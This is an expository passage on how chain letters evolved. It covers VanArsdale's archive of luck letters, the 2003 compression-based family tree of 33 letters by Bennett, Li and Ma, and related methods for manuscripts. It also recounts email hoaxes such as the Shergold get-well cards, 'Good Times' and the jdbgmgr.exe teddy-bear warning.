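People copied the whole page, so everything on the winning letter became common whether or not it had helped. The earliest known letter with the full postscript has three other new phrases. The first makes the promise of good luck conditional, "provided you in turn send it back out." The second gives a reason for not sending money, which is that fate has no price on it. The third, in the middle of the second half, is "I, myself, now forward it to you". Any of these phrases, or the postscript itself, could have spread without helping the letter succeed.

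One way to identify a rider is to check whether letters keep circulating after copyists lose it. "I, myself, now forward it to you" had vanished from all joined letters by 1984, yet they went on circulating in large numbers, so the phrase probably never mattered. The remark about fate lasted, but VanArsdale can't see how it could have affected circulation, because the letter already told people not to send money.

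The condition is a more plausible explanation for the variant's success. It made the older half of the letter also promise good luck only after the copies were sent. When people began emailing the letter, a common version kept the condition but lost the whole postscript. A paper version from the 1990s also did well without the words "It works", though it had gained a popular new title. VanArsdale concludes that it is nearly impossible to tell whether the condition or the postscript persuaded more people. He named the capture after "It works", but those words may have been copied along with the letter without helping it spread.

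Photocopying made riders harder to get rid of. If a new letter has an R of 1.2 and nobody retypes it for 13 generations, the total number of identical copies is

20 × (1.2¹⁴ − 1) ÷ (1.2 − 1) ≈ 1,184

All the copies descended from one letter inherit its accidental details. This seems to be how the man who died after throwing the letter away got his final name. He was Zorin Barrachilli in 1974, and copyists turned him into Zarin Rurreasville, Brian Barbialle and Colin Holschild, among others. In 1983, a letter that was about to become extremely successful happened to call him Dalan Fairchild, and almost every later letter used that surname. The surname also lasted because it is easy to repair. Someone who can read only half of "Fairchild" on a bad photocopy can guess the rest, which isn't true of "Rurreasville." This helped preserve the name once the letter was spreading, but it gave nobody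 a reason to copy the letter.

The story of the general in the Philippines changed in a similar way. In a letter from 1975 he lost his "wife" instead of his "life", probably because of a typing error. The change didn't catch on at the time, but the successful letter of 1983 also had it, and no later letter in the archive goes back to "life". This change, too, seems to have spread only because the letter containing it was successful. VanArsdale isn't certain, because the blindness postcards of 1941 had done well by threatening a member of the reader's family, so the change to "wife" may itself have helped the letter spread.

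### The captures of the 1980s

Until the early 1980s, most of these letters opened with a garbled verse from Proverbs. In 1983 two new titles appeared, "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic" and "With love all things are possible." The first letters with these titles have almost the same text as three untitled ones from the same year, so VanArsdale traces them all to one recent ancestor. Letters with the old verse disappear from the archive after 1983.

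Neither title drove out the other, however, and both were still circulating more than ten years later. VanArsdale suggests they had different readers, since teenagers might have used the first for flirting, while the second could pass for a Bible verse. If he is right, a capture removes only letters competing for the same people. Copyists eventually put both titles on one page, and in 1996 and 1997 more than half of the letters he collected descended from these combinations.

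Someone, probably for ethical reasons, made another version in the early 1980s that left out the story of the man who threw the letter away and died. That version disappeared within about two years. Its disappearance is consistent with the threat having persuaded people to copy the letter, but the new titles arrived at the same time and could have displaced it anyway.

A change to the general's story is better evidence that a single feature can help a letter spread. In a "Kiss" letter from 1986, his wife wins $50,000 in a lottery before she dies, and he receives the money four days after deciding to send the letter. VanArsdale suspects that a copyist typed "she" for "he" and that someone else then tried to make sense of the result. Of the "Kiss" letters from 1984 to 1998, 24 have the new story and 8 have the old one, which disappears by 1990. VanArsdale compared the two groups and found no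 other new feature that could explain the difference. He thinks mentioning a lottery near the top of the page helped, because people would see it before they lost interest.

### The woman who got a new car

A new variant also took over among the "Love" letters. One from July 1988 has a new testimonial about a young woman in California who receives the letter when it is faded and barely readable. She promises herself to retype it but puts it aside, and then has various problems, including expensive car repairs. She finally types it and gets a new car. This story appears in none of the 15 "Love" letters from 1984 to 1986 and in 24 of the 25 from 1990 to 1992.

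The story may have worked by getting people to retype the letter before it became unreadable, which no other testimonial encouraged. Some people clearly did retype it. One copyist added that they had retyped the letter "again today in 1995", and another letter lists 20 dates on which people had supposedly retyped it, ten of them in 1992. Lines of letters with the story would then have stayed legible, while others faded and were thrown away. Retyping also takes time and introduces new mistakes, which must have offset some of this advantage.

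VanArsdale has a second explanation, which he finds less interesting in theory but possibly more important in practice. Cars break down often, and always seemingly at a bad time, so this lose-win story fits many readers who have missed the deadline. The new car may also have appealed to people who played the lottery and had already chosen what to buy.

The two explanations lead to different expectations. If retyping was the reason, "Love" letters with the story should be more legible on average than those without it. VanArsdale checked his collection for this difference but had too few letters to tell. Not every copyist thought the repairs were essential. The Paper Chain Letter Archive has a letter posted in Albuquerque in September 1995 in which the woman has "various problems" and gets her car, but the letter leaves out the repair bill.

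That letter also ends with "SAINT JUDE" in capitals. The saint's name was already on a "Love" letter in 1987, a year before the car story, and the first letter with the story must have been closely related to it, so St Jude became common along with the car story. VanArsdale guesses that the name was mostly a rider, with perhaps a small effect of its own. A later rider came from a bad photocopy. The general's wife had always died "six days" after he received the letter, but a copyist apparently misread "six" as "51", and for years many "Love" letters had her die after 51 days. Letters with the original six days survived alongside them, so the mistake doesn't seem to have affected the letter's spread much.

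### A chain letter for important people

In 1990 a different luck letter began to circulate among journalists, entertainers and executives. It asked for only five copies and warned mildly of bad luck. Its text came from a type that dominated the 1950s and had otherwise died out by the end of the 1960s. The text had survived because somebody had put it at the bottom of an office joke about ruined millionaires and a healthy old golfer. The joke's moral was to stop worrying about business and play more golf.

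By the middle of 1990 at least one line of copies had lost the joke, and people had started to attach the cover letters of earlier senders. These were usually on company stationery and named the five people who would get the next copies. The five packets in VanArsdale's archive each contain 17 to 48 cover letters. *Spy* magazine published a chart tracing the letter through more than 165 people.

Many senders wrote that they were forwarding the letter out of fear, and the Associated Press reported that media barons had given in to superstition. VanArsdale doesn't believe most of these senders. He thinks their confessions of superstition were a joking cover for social motives. The packet showed everyone further down the chain that a famous person had thought of the sender as a friend, and it gave the sender a chance to be witty on the same subject. One British architect was more open and told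 his recipients that there might be "a good new business contact amongst this lot."

People can be both afraid and vain, and a cover letter that the whole industry may read is poor evidence of its writer's motives. The history of the text is better evidence for VanArsdale's view. The same few sentences had stopped circulating without other material about twenty years earlier, and they began circulating again when people sent them with letters from celebrities. By then the chain letter was little more than an instruction on how many copies to make, and the packet gave people a reason to make them.

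It continued for several years and moved from one profession to another. In 1995 the *British Medical Journal* published a complaint about the "wad of memos", which had by then reached the Ministry of Defence and the National Health Service. VanArsdale compares it to chickenpox, because people who had passed it on once rarely did so again.

### The decline of paper letters

VanArsdale collected 18 English-language luck letters on paper that circulated in 1995, 20 from 1996, 9 from 1997, 3 from 1998 and 1 from 1999. He has 8 from 2000 to 2008 and none from 2009 to 2011, when his table ends. The last is "The Financial Blessings Letter" of 2008, which promises that God will reward the sender with money. It has most of the old testimonials but leaves out the death of the man who didn't believe.

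He looked for letters less actively after 1997, which accounts for some of the drop. He argues that he would still have found many more if circulation had been even a tenth of what it was. His figures don't quite support this. A tenth of the 1995 and 1996 level would be about two letters a year, and he found 11 in the eight years from 1998 to 2005. The figures do support a fall of about 90 percent, and he found only one letter from the following six years, which suggests that circulation fell further.

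VanArsdale had predicted this on June 7, 1995, when his collection was growing faster than ever. In *Extinction of paper luck chains* (VanArsdale, 1995), he told a mailing list of folklorists that luck letters would "totally disappear from the US mail by the year 2000." He reasoned that because these letters had lasted for most of a century without dying out or multiplying out of control, their R must have been very close to 1 over the long run. He thought that something kept bringing it back there. Immunization lowered R when letters were common, and R rose again when they became rare and people grew up who had never received one.

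Email interrupted the second half of this cycle. Young people were getting email accounts before they got any regular mail, and paper letters mostly went to householders and people at work. A teenager's first luck letter would therefore come by email, and a later paper one would be nothing new. A better paper letter wouldn't help, he added, because someone would put it on the internet.

This prediction about the year 2000 was slightly wrong, since a few letters were still in the mail years later. But it was right about the direction and roughly right about the date, which is impressive because he made it before the fall was visible in his own collection. Its accuracy doesn't prove that he had the right mechanism, and he later added two more causes. People who wanted to obey a paper letter could do so by email, which saved them the cost of twenty stamps, and people who searched the web for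 a phrase from their letter found pages making fun of it. Email could have contributed from the start of the decline. Web searches probably did more to keep paper letters from recovering than to begin the decline, since his numbers had already collapsed by 1998, when Google was founded.

One kind of paper chain letter did well after 2000, and it circulated among children, who were supposed to have moved to email. It told them that they would get into the Guinness book of records if nobody broke the chain, and that the post office was keeping track. Some versions were for "KIDS ONLY", which kept them away from adults who would have thrown them out. The archive has nine of these letters from 2005 to 2009, compared with two luck letters. Children who had email still sent them by post, perhaps because the post office was supposed to be tracking the record.

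## Reconstructing the family tree of 33 chain letters

VanArsdale worked out which letters descended from which by comparing their wording himself. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma did this mostly by computer, using 33 versions of the joined letter from 1980 to 1995. Bennett, a physicist at IBM, owned the letters and had mentioned them to Li, a computer scientist, on a hike in Hong Kong. Li and Ma worked in bioinformatics, where researchers infer family trees from DNA. The three argued that for biologists to trust these methods, they should also work on chain letters, which are about as long as a gene (2,000 characters) and much easier to read.

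Nearly all the letters were faded photocopies of typed pages. Together they had 15 titles, 23 names for the office employee who loses his job, and 25 names for the supposed author. The researchers left out six letters in French, Dutch and German. They retyped the rest in lower case, without dates, notes or line breaks, and numbered them L1 to L33 in no particular order.

### Why the usual method failed

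They first tried multiple alignment, a standard method for comparing genes. It lines the texts up to match as many passages as possible, and treats texts with more matches as closer relatives. But it only finds matches that come in the same order in every text, and letters L12 and L26 had their sentences in a different order from the others.

Leaving those two out didn't solve the problem. The tree for the other 31 letters showed L6, L7 and L13 as close relatives, which seemed wrong. All three are short, and short letters have fewer places where they can differ. Suppose two long letters differ in 40 words out of 400, and two short ones in 20 out of 200. Each pair differs in a tenth of its words, but a count of differences makes the short pair look twice as close.

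The same thing happens with genomes. *The Similarity Metric*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of two closely related bacteria, one with about 1.9 million units of DNA and the other with 4.8 million. A distance that doesn't adjust for length could group the smaller one with an unrelated species whose genome is about the same size.

### Measuring relatedness by compression

A compression program such as zip makes a file smaller by finding repetitions, which it doesn't need to store in full each time. Bennett and colleagues used this to compare letters. If two letters have nothing in common, compressing them together takes about as much space as compressing them separately. If they share many phrases, the program finds the repetition and the joint file is smaller. Their measure is

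relatedness = (size of A compressed + size of B compressed − size of both compressed together) ÷ size of both compressed together

Suppose that letters A and B each compress to 1,000 bytes, and that the two together compress to 1,250. Their relatedness is

(1,000 + 1,000 − 1,250) ÷ 1,250 = 0.6

The result would be 1 for two identical letters, which would take up only 1,000 bytes together, and 0 for two unrelated letters, which would take up 2,000. If both letters were half as long, at 500 bytes each and 625 together, the result would still be 0.6, so short letters no longer look more similar than they are. Rearranging sentences also has little effect, because the program can find a repeated phrase anywhere in the file.

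The values depend on the compression program. An ideal program would compress every file to its smallest possible size, but mathematicians have proved that no program can do this. Bennett and colleagues used GenCompress, which Xin Chen had written to compress DNA sequences.

### From a table to a tree

The program calculates a relatedness value for each of the 528 pairs among the 33 letters. The next task is to find a tree that puts letters with high relatedness close together. *Phylogeny*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides that uses the study as an example, gives the number of possible trees for n letters as 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 5). For 33 letters, that is about 1.8 × 10⁴² trees, too many to check one by one.

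The researchers used a shortcut called neighbor joining. It works with distances, which are small for close relatives. One way to get a distance is to subtract the relatedness from 1. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It picks two letters that are close to each other compared with their distances from the rest.
2. It joins them at a fork, which stands for their common ancestor.
3. It calculates the distance from the fork to every remaining letter, and from then on treats the fork as if it were a letter.

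If two letters are 0.2 apart and each is 0.5 from a third, the distance from the fork that joins the pair to the third letter is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4. The program continues until all the letters are connected.

The resulting tree has no direction. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, so the table doesn't show which came first. In *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, Merivuori and Roos illustrate this with invented sentences that include "Tweety is a bird", "Sweety is a bird" and "Sweety has a bird". "Sweety is a bird" clearly belongs between the other two, but the changes could have started from any of the three.

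Researchers must choose the tree's root, the point that represents the ancestor of all the letters. Biologists often do this by adding a distant relative, and Bennett and colleagues used a chicken to root a tree of mammals. They placed the root of the chain letter tree near L15, one of the two oldest of the 14 dated letters.

### How well the tree fits the letters

Bennett and colleagues call their result almost a "perfect" phylogeny (family tree). They mean that letters sharing a distinctive feature nearly always sit together in one part of the tree, so nearly every change could have happened just once. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence for the tree, because the text the program compared included the distinctive phrases.

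The dated letters in VanArsdale's archive are a better test, because the program did not use dates, and the researchers used them only to choose the root. The table compares each change's position in the tree with the earliest dated letter that has it.

| Change | Position in the tree | Earliest dated letter |
|---|---|---|
| Good luck only if the reader sends the letter on | Before the changes below | 1979 |
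| Title from Matthew 21:22 | After the condition about sending | 1980 |
| "Love" title | After the Matthew title | June 1983 |
| "Kiss" title | After the "Love" title | October 1983 |
| Wife wins $50,000 in a lottery | Among the "Kiss" letters | 1986 |
| St Jude | Among the "Love" letters | 1987 |
| Woman in California gets a new car | Among the St Jude letters | 1988 |

The order in the tree never conflicts with the dates. VanArsdale also checked the tree against details of the 33 letters and was impressed, especially by its tips. For example, L16, L24 and L27 are the only letters with "George Welch" instead of "Gene Welch", and only L16 has "South Africa" instead of "South America". The tree places L24 and L27 closest to each other, with L16 next closest. VanArsdale had thought that the "Kiss" and "Love" letters didn't descend from letters with the Matthew title, but the tree led him to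 look again and decide that they probably did.

A sample of 33 letters can still miss intermediate versions. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the car story and the change from "six days" to "51 days" appeared at the same time, but VanArsdale's archive shows that the change to "51 days" came later. Bennett's collection had too few letters from the period in between to separate the two changes.

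### Which parts changed most

The instructions a letter needs to spread hardly changed. The punishments for people who broke the chain varied more, and unfamiliar names varied most. The office employee, for example, appears as Carlo Dadditt, Carla Craduit, Gorco Brent and many other names. Bennett and colleagues compare this with enzymes, in which the parts that do the chemical work stay almost the same while other parts change freely.

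They mention two possible reasons. One is that a letter that has lost its request for copies won't get copied. The other is that a blurred request is easier to repair than a blurred name, as with the testimonials, whose plots outlasted their names. The tree can't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same result.

Some readers did remember the names. Bennett, Li and Ma's *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999), which has the texts and the table of distances, includes a woman's account of showing her letter to a friend, who said that "Gene Wall" was supposed to be General Walsh and called the letter a fake.

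When the general's "life" became his "wife", a pronoun also changed. The money came before "his death" in most letters that predate the "Love" title, and before "her death" in later ones. Either change alone would spoil the story, and Bennett and colleagues compare the pair to compensating mutations, where a second change in a gene makes up for the damage done by the first.

The comparison with biology describes the result well, but the process was probably different. In biology, the second mutation is also an accident, but a typist who has just written "wife" can see that "his death" no longer makes sense and correct it on the same page. The tree doesn't show whether one person made both changes or a later copyist repaired the story.

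### A letter with two parents

L28 doesn't fit the tree. It has the car story and belongs to the St Jude group, where the air force officer normally receives $470,000. But in L28 he receives $70,000, as in older letters, and the man in the Philippines is "Gen. Welch", a rank otherwise found only in letters that predate the "Love" title. L28 also doesn't mention the 51 days.

A copyist is unlikely to have restored several old details by accident. Bennett and colleagues conclude that somebody combined two letters while typing L28, or possibly L21, a St Jude letter without the car story. The missing 51 days don't need this explanation, because the car story had already circulated with six days, but the money and the general are still good evidence for it.

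VanArsdale gives more examples of such transfers, in which a copyist adds text from another letter. By comparing details, he found at least five separate occasions in the 1990s when someone combined the "Kiss" and "Love" letters. He suspects this was common throughout the century. If so, many letters had more than one parent, which an ordinary tree can't show because it gives each letter only one.

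Borrowed text can also put a whole branch in the wrong place. Bennett and colleagues describe a tree of languages that Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto made by compressing 52 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The tree was surprisingly good, but it made English a close relative of French. English is a Germanic language that borrowed many French words after the Norman Conquest.

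### Whether "Kiss" came from "Love"

In the tree, the "Kiss" title descends from the "Love" title. Bennett and colleagues support this with the sum Welch received, which was $775,000 in the oldest letters, $7,755,000 in the "Love" letters and $7,755 in nearly all the "Kiss" letters. It is simpler for the sum to have gained a digit and then lost three zeros than to have dropped from $775,000 to $7,755 and then risen to $7,755,000.

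VanArsdale thinks the tree is wrong here. The first letters with either title closely match the untitled ones of 1983, so he concludes that two people added different titles to copies of an untitled letter. Bennett's collection apparently had no such letter, so the program could not include one as a possible ancestor. The sums of money are weak evidence against this explanation, because copyists often misplace a digit or a comma and the same mistake can happen more than once.

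He also objects to the measure itself. The "Love" title has 35 characters and the "Kiss" title has 61. Suppose an untitled letter compresses to 1,000 bytes, the "Love" title adds 25 bytes and the "Kiss" title adds 45. Since each titled letter contains the whole untitled one, the values are

- untitled and "Love": 1,000 ÷ 1,025 ≈ 0.976
- untitled and "Kiss": 1,000 ÷ 1,045 ≈ 0.957

"Kiss" looks like a more distant relative, although in both cases somebody added one title to the same letter. VanArsdale suggests leaving titles out of the calculation.

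This flaw in the measure may not have caused the error. Neighbor joining allows one branch of a fork to be longer than the other, so a long title should mainly lengthen the branch that leads to the "Kiss" letters. The missing untitled letter is the more serious problem.

VanArsdale's own reconstruction is also uncertain. The word used for the letter itself is "prayer" in letters with a verse from Proverbs at the top, "quote" in those with the Matthew title, and "paper" in some of the untitled, "Kiss" and "Love" letters. He supposes that a letter lost its title, and that someone then replaced "quote" with "paper" because there was no longer a quotation. But "paper" could be a misreading of "prayer", in which case the "paper" letters would descend directly from those with the verse from Proverbs. He admits that some other histories are about as likely as the one he prefers.

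### The 2019 reanalysis

*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on a blog about phylogenetic networks, makes a more general objection. Compression measures every kind of similarity, but only some similarities are evidence of close descent. For example, two letters that both say "New England" probably share an ancestor in which somebody had changed "the Netherlands" to "New England", but two that kept the original "the Netherlands" could be only distantly related.

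Bennett and colleagues report an example of similarity without copying, although they present it as a success for their measure. When they used it to look for plagiarism in programming assignments, it flagged two that the instructor could not connect. The students, who had immunity, said they had discussed how to approach the problem but written their programs separately.

The 2019 post reanalyzes the same table of distances with a method called NeighborNet. Where the distances support conflicting groups, this method draws a web of connections instead of forcing every letter onto a single branch. The result was not very tree-like. It had a few fairly clear groups, but L2, L13, L23 and L31 did not clearly belong to any of them. Many letters were at the ends of long lines because much of their text differed from that of any other letter.

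The long lines would be expected if every typist made new mistakes. The web is harder to interpret because it could have come from transfers between letters, the same misspelling in unrelated letters, or a measure that mixes different kinds of similarity. The post concludes that nobody knows whether the 2003 tree is the true history. That is fair for the finer branches in the middle of the tree, but the main sequence of changes has better support because it agrees with dates that weren't given to the program.

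### Family trees of manuscripts

Scholars of medieval texts had been working on the same problem for much longer. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and passed on each other's mistakes, so scholars can use shared mistakes to draw a family tree, called a stemma. *Phylomemetics* describes how Robinson and O'Hara analyzed an Old Norse poem with biologists' software in the early 1990s. Their tree agreed well with one scholars had made by traditional means, partly from records about the scribes.

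Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki, in *A Compression-Based Method for Stemmatic Analysis*, cite the chain letter study but use compression differently. Their program searches for the tree that requires the least new information to produce all the copies. In their example, changing "sanctus" to "beatus" adds five bytes and changing "ex" to "in" adds three. The program also reconstructs the texts of lost manuscripts at the forks. They applied it to about fifty manuscripts of the legend of St Henry of Finland. The results mostly agreed with earlier scholarship and included some groups that scholars had not noticed.

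Agreement with scholars doesn't prove that a tree is right, since the scholars could be wrong. For a stricter test, researchers have made artificial collections by copying a text by hand and recording which copy came from which. Merivuori and Roos used a collection of 67 copies but gave the program only 37 of them, some with passages removed, to imitate the losses in real collections.

Merivuori and Roos tested the normalized compression distance, a later relative of the chain letter measure. *Compression-based Similarity* (2011) defines it as the size of the joint file minus the smaller of the two separate files, divided by the larger. For the 1,000-byte letters in the first example, the distance is (1,250 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.25. They scored each tree by how often it correctly showed which of two copies was closer to a third. The program scored 53 percent, compared with about 50 percent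 for guessing and 76 percent for the best known method.

Missing passages caused much of the trouble, and they also distort the 2003 measure. Suppose a complete letter compresses to 1,000 bytes, and a close relative, identical except for a lost passage, compresses to 800. Their relatedness is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. Now suppose a letter from another lineage has lost the same passage and also compresses to 800 bytes, and the two short letters together compress to 850. Their relatedness is (800 + 800 − 850) ÷ 850 ≈ 0.88, so the first short letter scores as closer to the one from another lineage than to its own close relative. When Merivuori and Roos filled the gaps with words picked at random from the same places in other copies, the score rose to 61 percent.

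This could affect chain letters, because copyists in several lineages independently left out the story of the man who threw the letter away and died. But the manuscript test was probably harder, because some texts had lost large portions and some scribes had copied from more than one source. Compression had done well on simpler collections. The test therefore casts more doubt on the position of letters with missing stories than on the whole tree.

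### Descent and success

Even a perfect tree would show only which letters descended from which, not why one variant spread more than others. The "Love" title, "New England" and "Gene Welch" all appear at the same point in the 2003 tree, and the tree would look the same whichever of them had persuaded people to make copies. The number of letters on a branch isn't a good measure of success either, because a large branch may mean that a version circulated widely, or only that it circulated among people who knew Bennett.

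A tree could help identify the cause of a variant's success if the same change had occurred independently on several branches, accompanied by different changes each time. If the letters with the shared change did better than their close relatives in every case, that change would be the most likely reason. But this would take many more than 33 letters, including ones that failed. Bennett and colleagues point out that many letters must have died out when too many recipients broke the chain, and that their texts may be lost forever.

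## Virus warnings and charity appeals forwarded by email, 1989 to 2002

Luck letters moved to email in the 1990s, but many forwarded emails instead asked readers to cheer up a dying child or save their friends from a computer virus. Charity chain letters had appealed to kindness since 1888, usually asking for money or used stamps, and the new messages asked for even less. *Virus Hoaxes*, a page of advice for computer users, concludes that most hoaxes "play on your need to help other people."

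### Craig Shergold's get-well cards

In 1989 Craig Shergold, a British boy with a brain tumor, asked people to send him enough get-well cards to break the world record. Another sick boy, Mario Morby, had already got into the Guinness book with his cards. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that some 10 million people, including President Reagan, had responded to a 1982 appeal for postcards to "Buddy", a Scottish boy with cancer who didn't exist. Some people confused the two boys, understandably, because a true appeal and an invented one look the same.

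Shergold's request for cards was genuine. Newspapers and television spread it in Britain and then, through the Children's Wish Foundation, in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), he had 16.25 million cards by May 1990 and 33 million by May 1991. Guinness gave him the record in 1992 and retired the category. By then he had been to the United States for treatment and had apparently recovered.

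The cards kept coming. Burkardt, in *This Is No Joke* (1994), describes appeals that still gave Shergold's age as seven and his cancer as incurable. Some called him "Craig Sherwood", and one gave the foundation's address as "Terimetera Center East" instead of Perimeter Center East. A version sent by fax asked for business cards, which office workers already had in their desks, instead of get-well cards. The foundation was paying for a full-time hotline for calls from well-wishers.

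Unlike early charity letters, the Shergold appeal had no built-in limit, and it never looked out of date because it always gave his age as seven. In *How Can I Recognise a Hoax?*, Germany's information security agency, the BSI, points out that hoaxes nearly always omit dates and use words like "yesterday", which has the same effect. People who read the appeal could also send a card and tell friends about it, whereas the news that Shergold had recovered gave them nothing to do.

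Many later versions named the Make-A-Wish Foundation as the recipient of the cards. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Make-A-Wish was never involved in the appeal, and people ignored its repeated requests to stop. People copying the appeal may have confused the foundation with Children's Wish, but the better-known name also made the appeal more believable.

The number of cards is uncertain after the first few years. Sources disagree even on when the total reached 33 million, which VanArsdale, following another researcher, dates to December 1990. Snopes gives a "guesstimate" of more than 200 million in all. Burkardt wrote in 1994 that as many as 300,000 were arriving each week. At that rate, the 167 million cards after the first 33 million would have taken almost 11 years, until about 2002. The larger total is possible, but only if people kept sending cards at the highest rate Burkardt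 mentions. The number of cards also can't be used to count the appeals, since a single newspaper article could bring in thousands of cards and people could forward the appeal without sending one.

### The "Good Times" warning

Hoaxes about computer viruses go back to at least October 1988, when somebody calling himself Mike RoChenle warned of a virus that spread through modems. The best-known one appeared in late 1994. CIAC (1994), the computer security response team of the US Department of Energy, published the text it had received. The message wished everyone a happy Chanukah and warned of an email on America Online called "Good Times" that would erase the reader's hard drive. It ended, "Forward this to all your friends. It may help them a lot."

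No such virus existed. CIAC explained that a virus could spread only if somebody ran a program, and that reading an email didn't do this. Only the warning spread. It reached people by email and caused them to send more email, much as the imaginary virus was supposed to, but it didn't contain the code that email worms use to mail themselves.

CIAC believed that an America Online user and a university student had started the warning at about the same time, intending it as a hoax, but it did not publish its evidence. Know Your Meme, a website on internet culture, dates the earliest known copy to November 15, 1994, but also mentions a claim that somebody had seen the warning that spring.

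The Good Times warning spread partly because people thought they had seen the virus. According to CIAC, many received a message with "Good Times" in the header, deleted it unread, believed they had saved their computers and told others. Some of the deleted messages must have been copies or discussions of the warning.

One man was watching for a similar virus, supposedly in messages with the subject "xxx-1". When he received an empty message with that subject, he panicked and scanned his computer for the first time in months. He found a virus that was already there, wrongly blamed the email and sent out his own alert.

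People who deleted every email with "Good Times" in the subject line also missed corrections with that subject. AUSCERT (1995), the Australian response team, advised people writing to someone who believed the warning to leave those two words out of the subject line. Deleting further copies of the warning did little to slow the hoax, because the people deleting them had already read it.

The Good Times hoax nearly disappeared after December 1994 but came back in April 1995. *Good Times Virus Hoax*, an advisory from that month, reports that the new version cited the Federal Communications Commission and America Online as having confirmed the virus. According to another version, the virus would put the processor into an "nth-complexity infinite binary loop." In a November 1996 bulletin, which Antia (1996) forwarded to a mailing list, CIAC pointed out that no such loop exists and that processors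 can run loops for weeks without damage.

In the bulletin, CIAC attributes the success of virus hoaxes to technical language and what it calls credibility by association. If a janitor at a large technology company forwards a warning, people outside the company tend to believe it because they assume the company knows about such things. CIAC offers no measurements, but its staff had seen many hoaxes. Many organizations could also lend a warning this credibility. *Good Times Virus Hoax Mini FAQ* (Jones, 1996) lists AT&T, Microsoft, NASA and the FCC itself among those that had reportedly fallen for the Good Times hoax, along with a rough count of "dozens or hundreds" of other companies.

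### The teddy bear file

At 10:10 a.m. on May 22, 2002, an administrative assistant in the technology office of Philadelphia's public schools forwarded a virus alert from a colleague at Temple University to a list of her contacts. It told readers to search their computers for a file called jdbgmgr.exe, which had a teddy bear icon, delete it without opening it, empty the recycle bin and warn everyone in their address books. She apologized for the inconvenience but wrote that this "should take all of 90 seconds."

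A recipient at the University of Pennsylvania found the file and forwarded the alert to about 75 addresses at 11:54. One of those people also found the file and sent the alert to an academic mailing list at 12:45. Less than an hour later, Smagorinsky replied to the list with "IGNORE THIS ADVISORY!!" and a page from the antivirus company Symantec, which had known about the hoax since April (Smagorinsky, 2002).

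A round of a paper luck letter took about a week, whereas this message went through three senders in under three hours. The number of copies was also much larger. If everyone who complies sends the message to 75 people, R reaches 1 when only one recipient in 75 complies.

The file was part of Windows. *Memetic Mass Mailers* (Lee, 2002) estimates that it was on 99 percent of normal Windows installations, so almost everyone who looked for it found it, with its odd bear icon. This seemed to confirm the warning, but a check is informative only if a clean computer would give a different result. If one computer in 1,000 really had such a virus, someone who found the file would still have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of being infected, because nearly all the clean computers had it too.

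Finding the file also gave each sender a true story to add. The woman in Pennsylvania wrote that she "too had the virus," and BankersOnline (2002) published a version that included "We checked, found and deleted it. Now it's your turn!" Somebody had to invent or collect the testimonials in a luck letter, but readers of this warning produced new ones by following its instructions, and their friends received these stories from someone they knew.

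Other details in the text explained away signs that the computer was not infected. The virus supposedly evaded detection by Norton and McAfee, which explained a clean scan, and waited 14 days before doing any damage, which explained why the computer still worked. The nine-day wait in the Birmingham luck letter had similarly delayed any test of its promise.

The teddy bear warning may have begun as an honest mistake. *Hoax virus alert could cripple Windows Java* (Leyden, 2002) connects it with Magistr, a real virus that could email infected copies of the file named in the warning. A nearly identical warning about another Windows file, sulfnbk.exe, had circulated in 2001. Lee thinks the 2001 warning was probably written in good faith but doubts that the teddy bear warning was, because Magistr was no longer new by 2002. Nobody seems to have identified the author, and readers had the same reasons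 to forward the warning whatever the author had intended.

The damage was mostly small. Leyden warned that Java programs might stop working without Jdbgmgr.exe, while Lee thought losing the file was at worst an inconvenience. Schulman (2002) wrote in *Microsoft Debugger Registrar for Java (Jdbgmgr.exe) Is Not a virus* that newer versions of Windows should restore it automatically, so a worried user who searched again would have found it.

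A version that Chappell (2003) posted to the same academic mailing list in *The Hoax* also explained how to send the warning. Readers were to open a new message, add every name in their address book as a blind copy and paste in the text. This helped people who didn't know how to write to all their contacts at once. Blind copying also hides the recipients from each other, so anyone who recognized the hoax could reply only to the sender.

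### Why people forwarded them

The table groups the main features of the three texts by the steps they served. Each feature's wording or content comes from one or more versions.

| Feature | Step | Shergold | Good Times | jdbgmgr.exe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed authority | Compliance | Make-A-Wish's name | FCC and America Online | A technology office's signature |
| Technical detail | Compliance | None | "infinite binary loop" | File name and search instructions |
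| Urgency | Retention and compliance | The boy is dying | The next email may erase the disk | Damage after 14 days |
| Duty to others | Compliance and distribution | A child's wish | "It may help them a lot" | Contacts probably have it too |
| Apparent confirmation | Compliance | News coverage of a real boy | Emails headed "Good Times" | The file is there |

Few features of these messages helped people copy them, because email programs already did the copying. The messages also did not need a quota, because "all your friends" usually meant more than nine people, and an address book supplied the names.

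Forwarding a virus warning also seemed worthwhile. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the warning is true, and that the virus would make a friend lose ten hours of work. Forwarding the warning takes the reader a few seconds. It saves the friend six minutes on average, and he spends 90 seconds looking for the file. On these figures, forwarding is worthwhile as long as the chance is above one in 400.

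The mistake is to overlook the option of checking the warning before forwarding it. If 75 people each spend 90 seconds looking for a file with a bear icon, they use almost two hours in total, whereas the sender could have looked up the file name in a few minutes. Forwarding the warning unchecked saves the sender those minutes but uses up other people's time.

Keeping quiet about a real virus was also riskier for a friendship than forwarding a false alarm. People could apologize for a false alarm, as a friend of Forbes, a contributor to a programmers' forum, did after trying to be helpful. It might be harder to explain to friends who had lost all their files why they hadn't been warned. Gordon, Ford and Wells (1997), in *Hoaxes & Hypes*, suggest less generous motives too. Passing on news of a deadly virus is exciting, much like gossip, and the person who always has the latest warning can become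 the office's "Virus Expert". They don't test how much any of these motives mattered, but all of them would lead people to forward the message.

CIAC estimated that one hoax would cost $41.7 million if everyone on the internet spent a minute reading and discarding it, according to *The Hoax Stops Here* in Black Enterprise. That equals a minute's pay for 50 million people at $50 an hour, but no hoax reached everyone. CIAC also calculated that if each person forwarded a message to ten others, the ninth round would produce a billion emails. That is correct (10⁹) only if nobody ignores the message.

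### Advisories and searches

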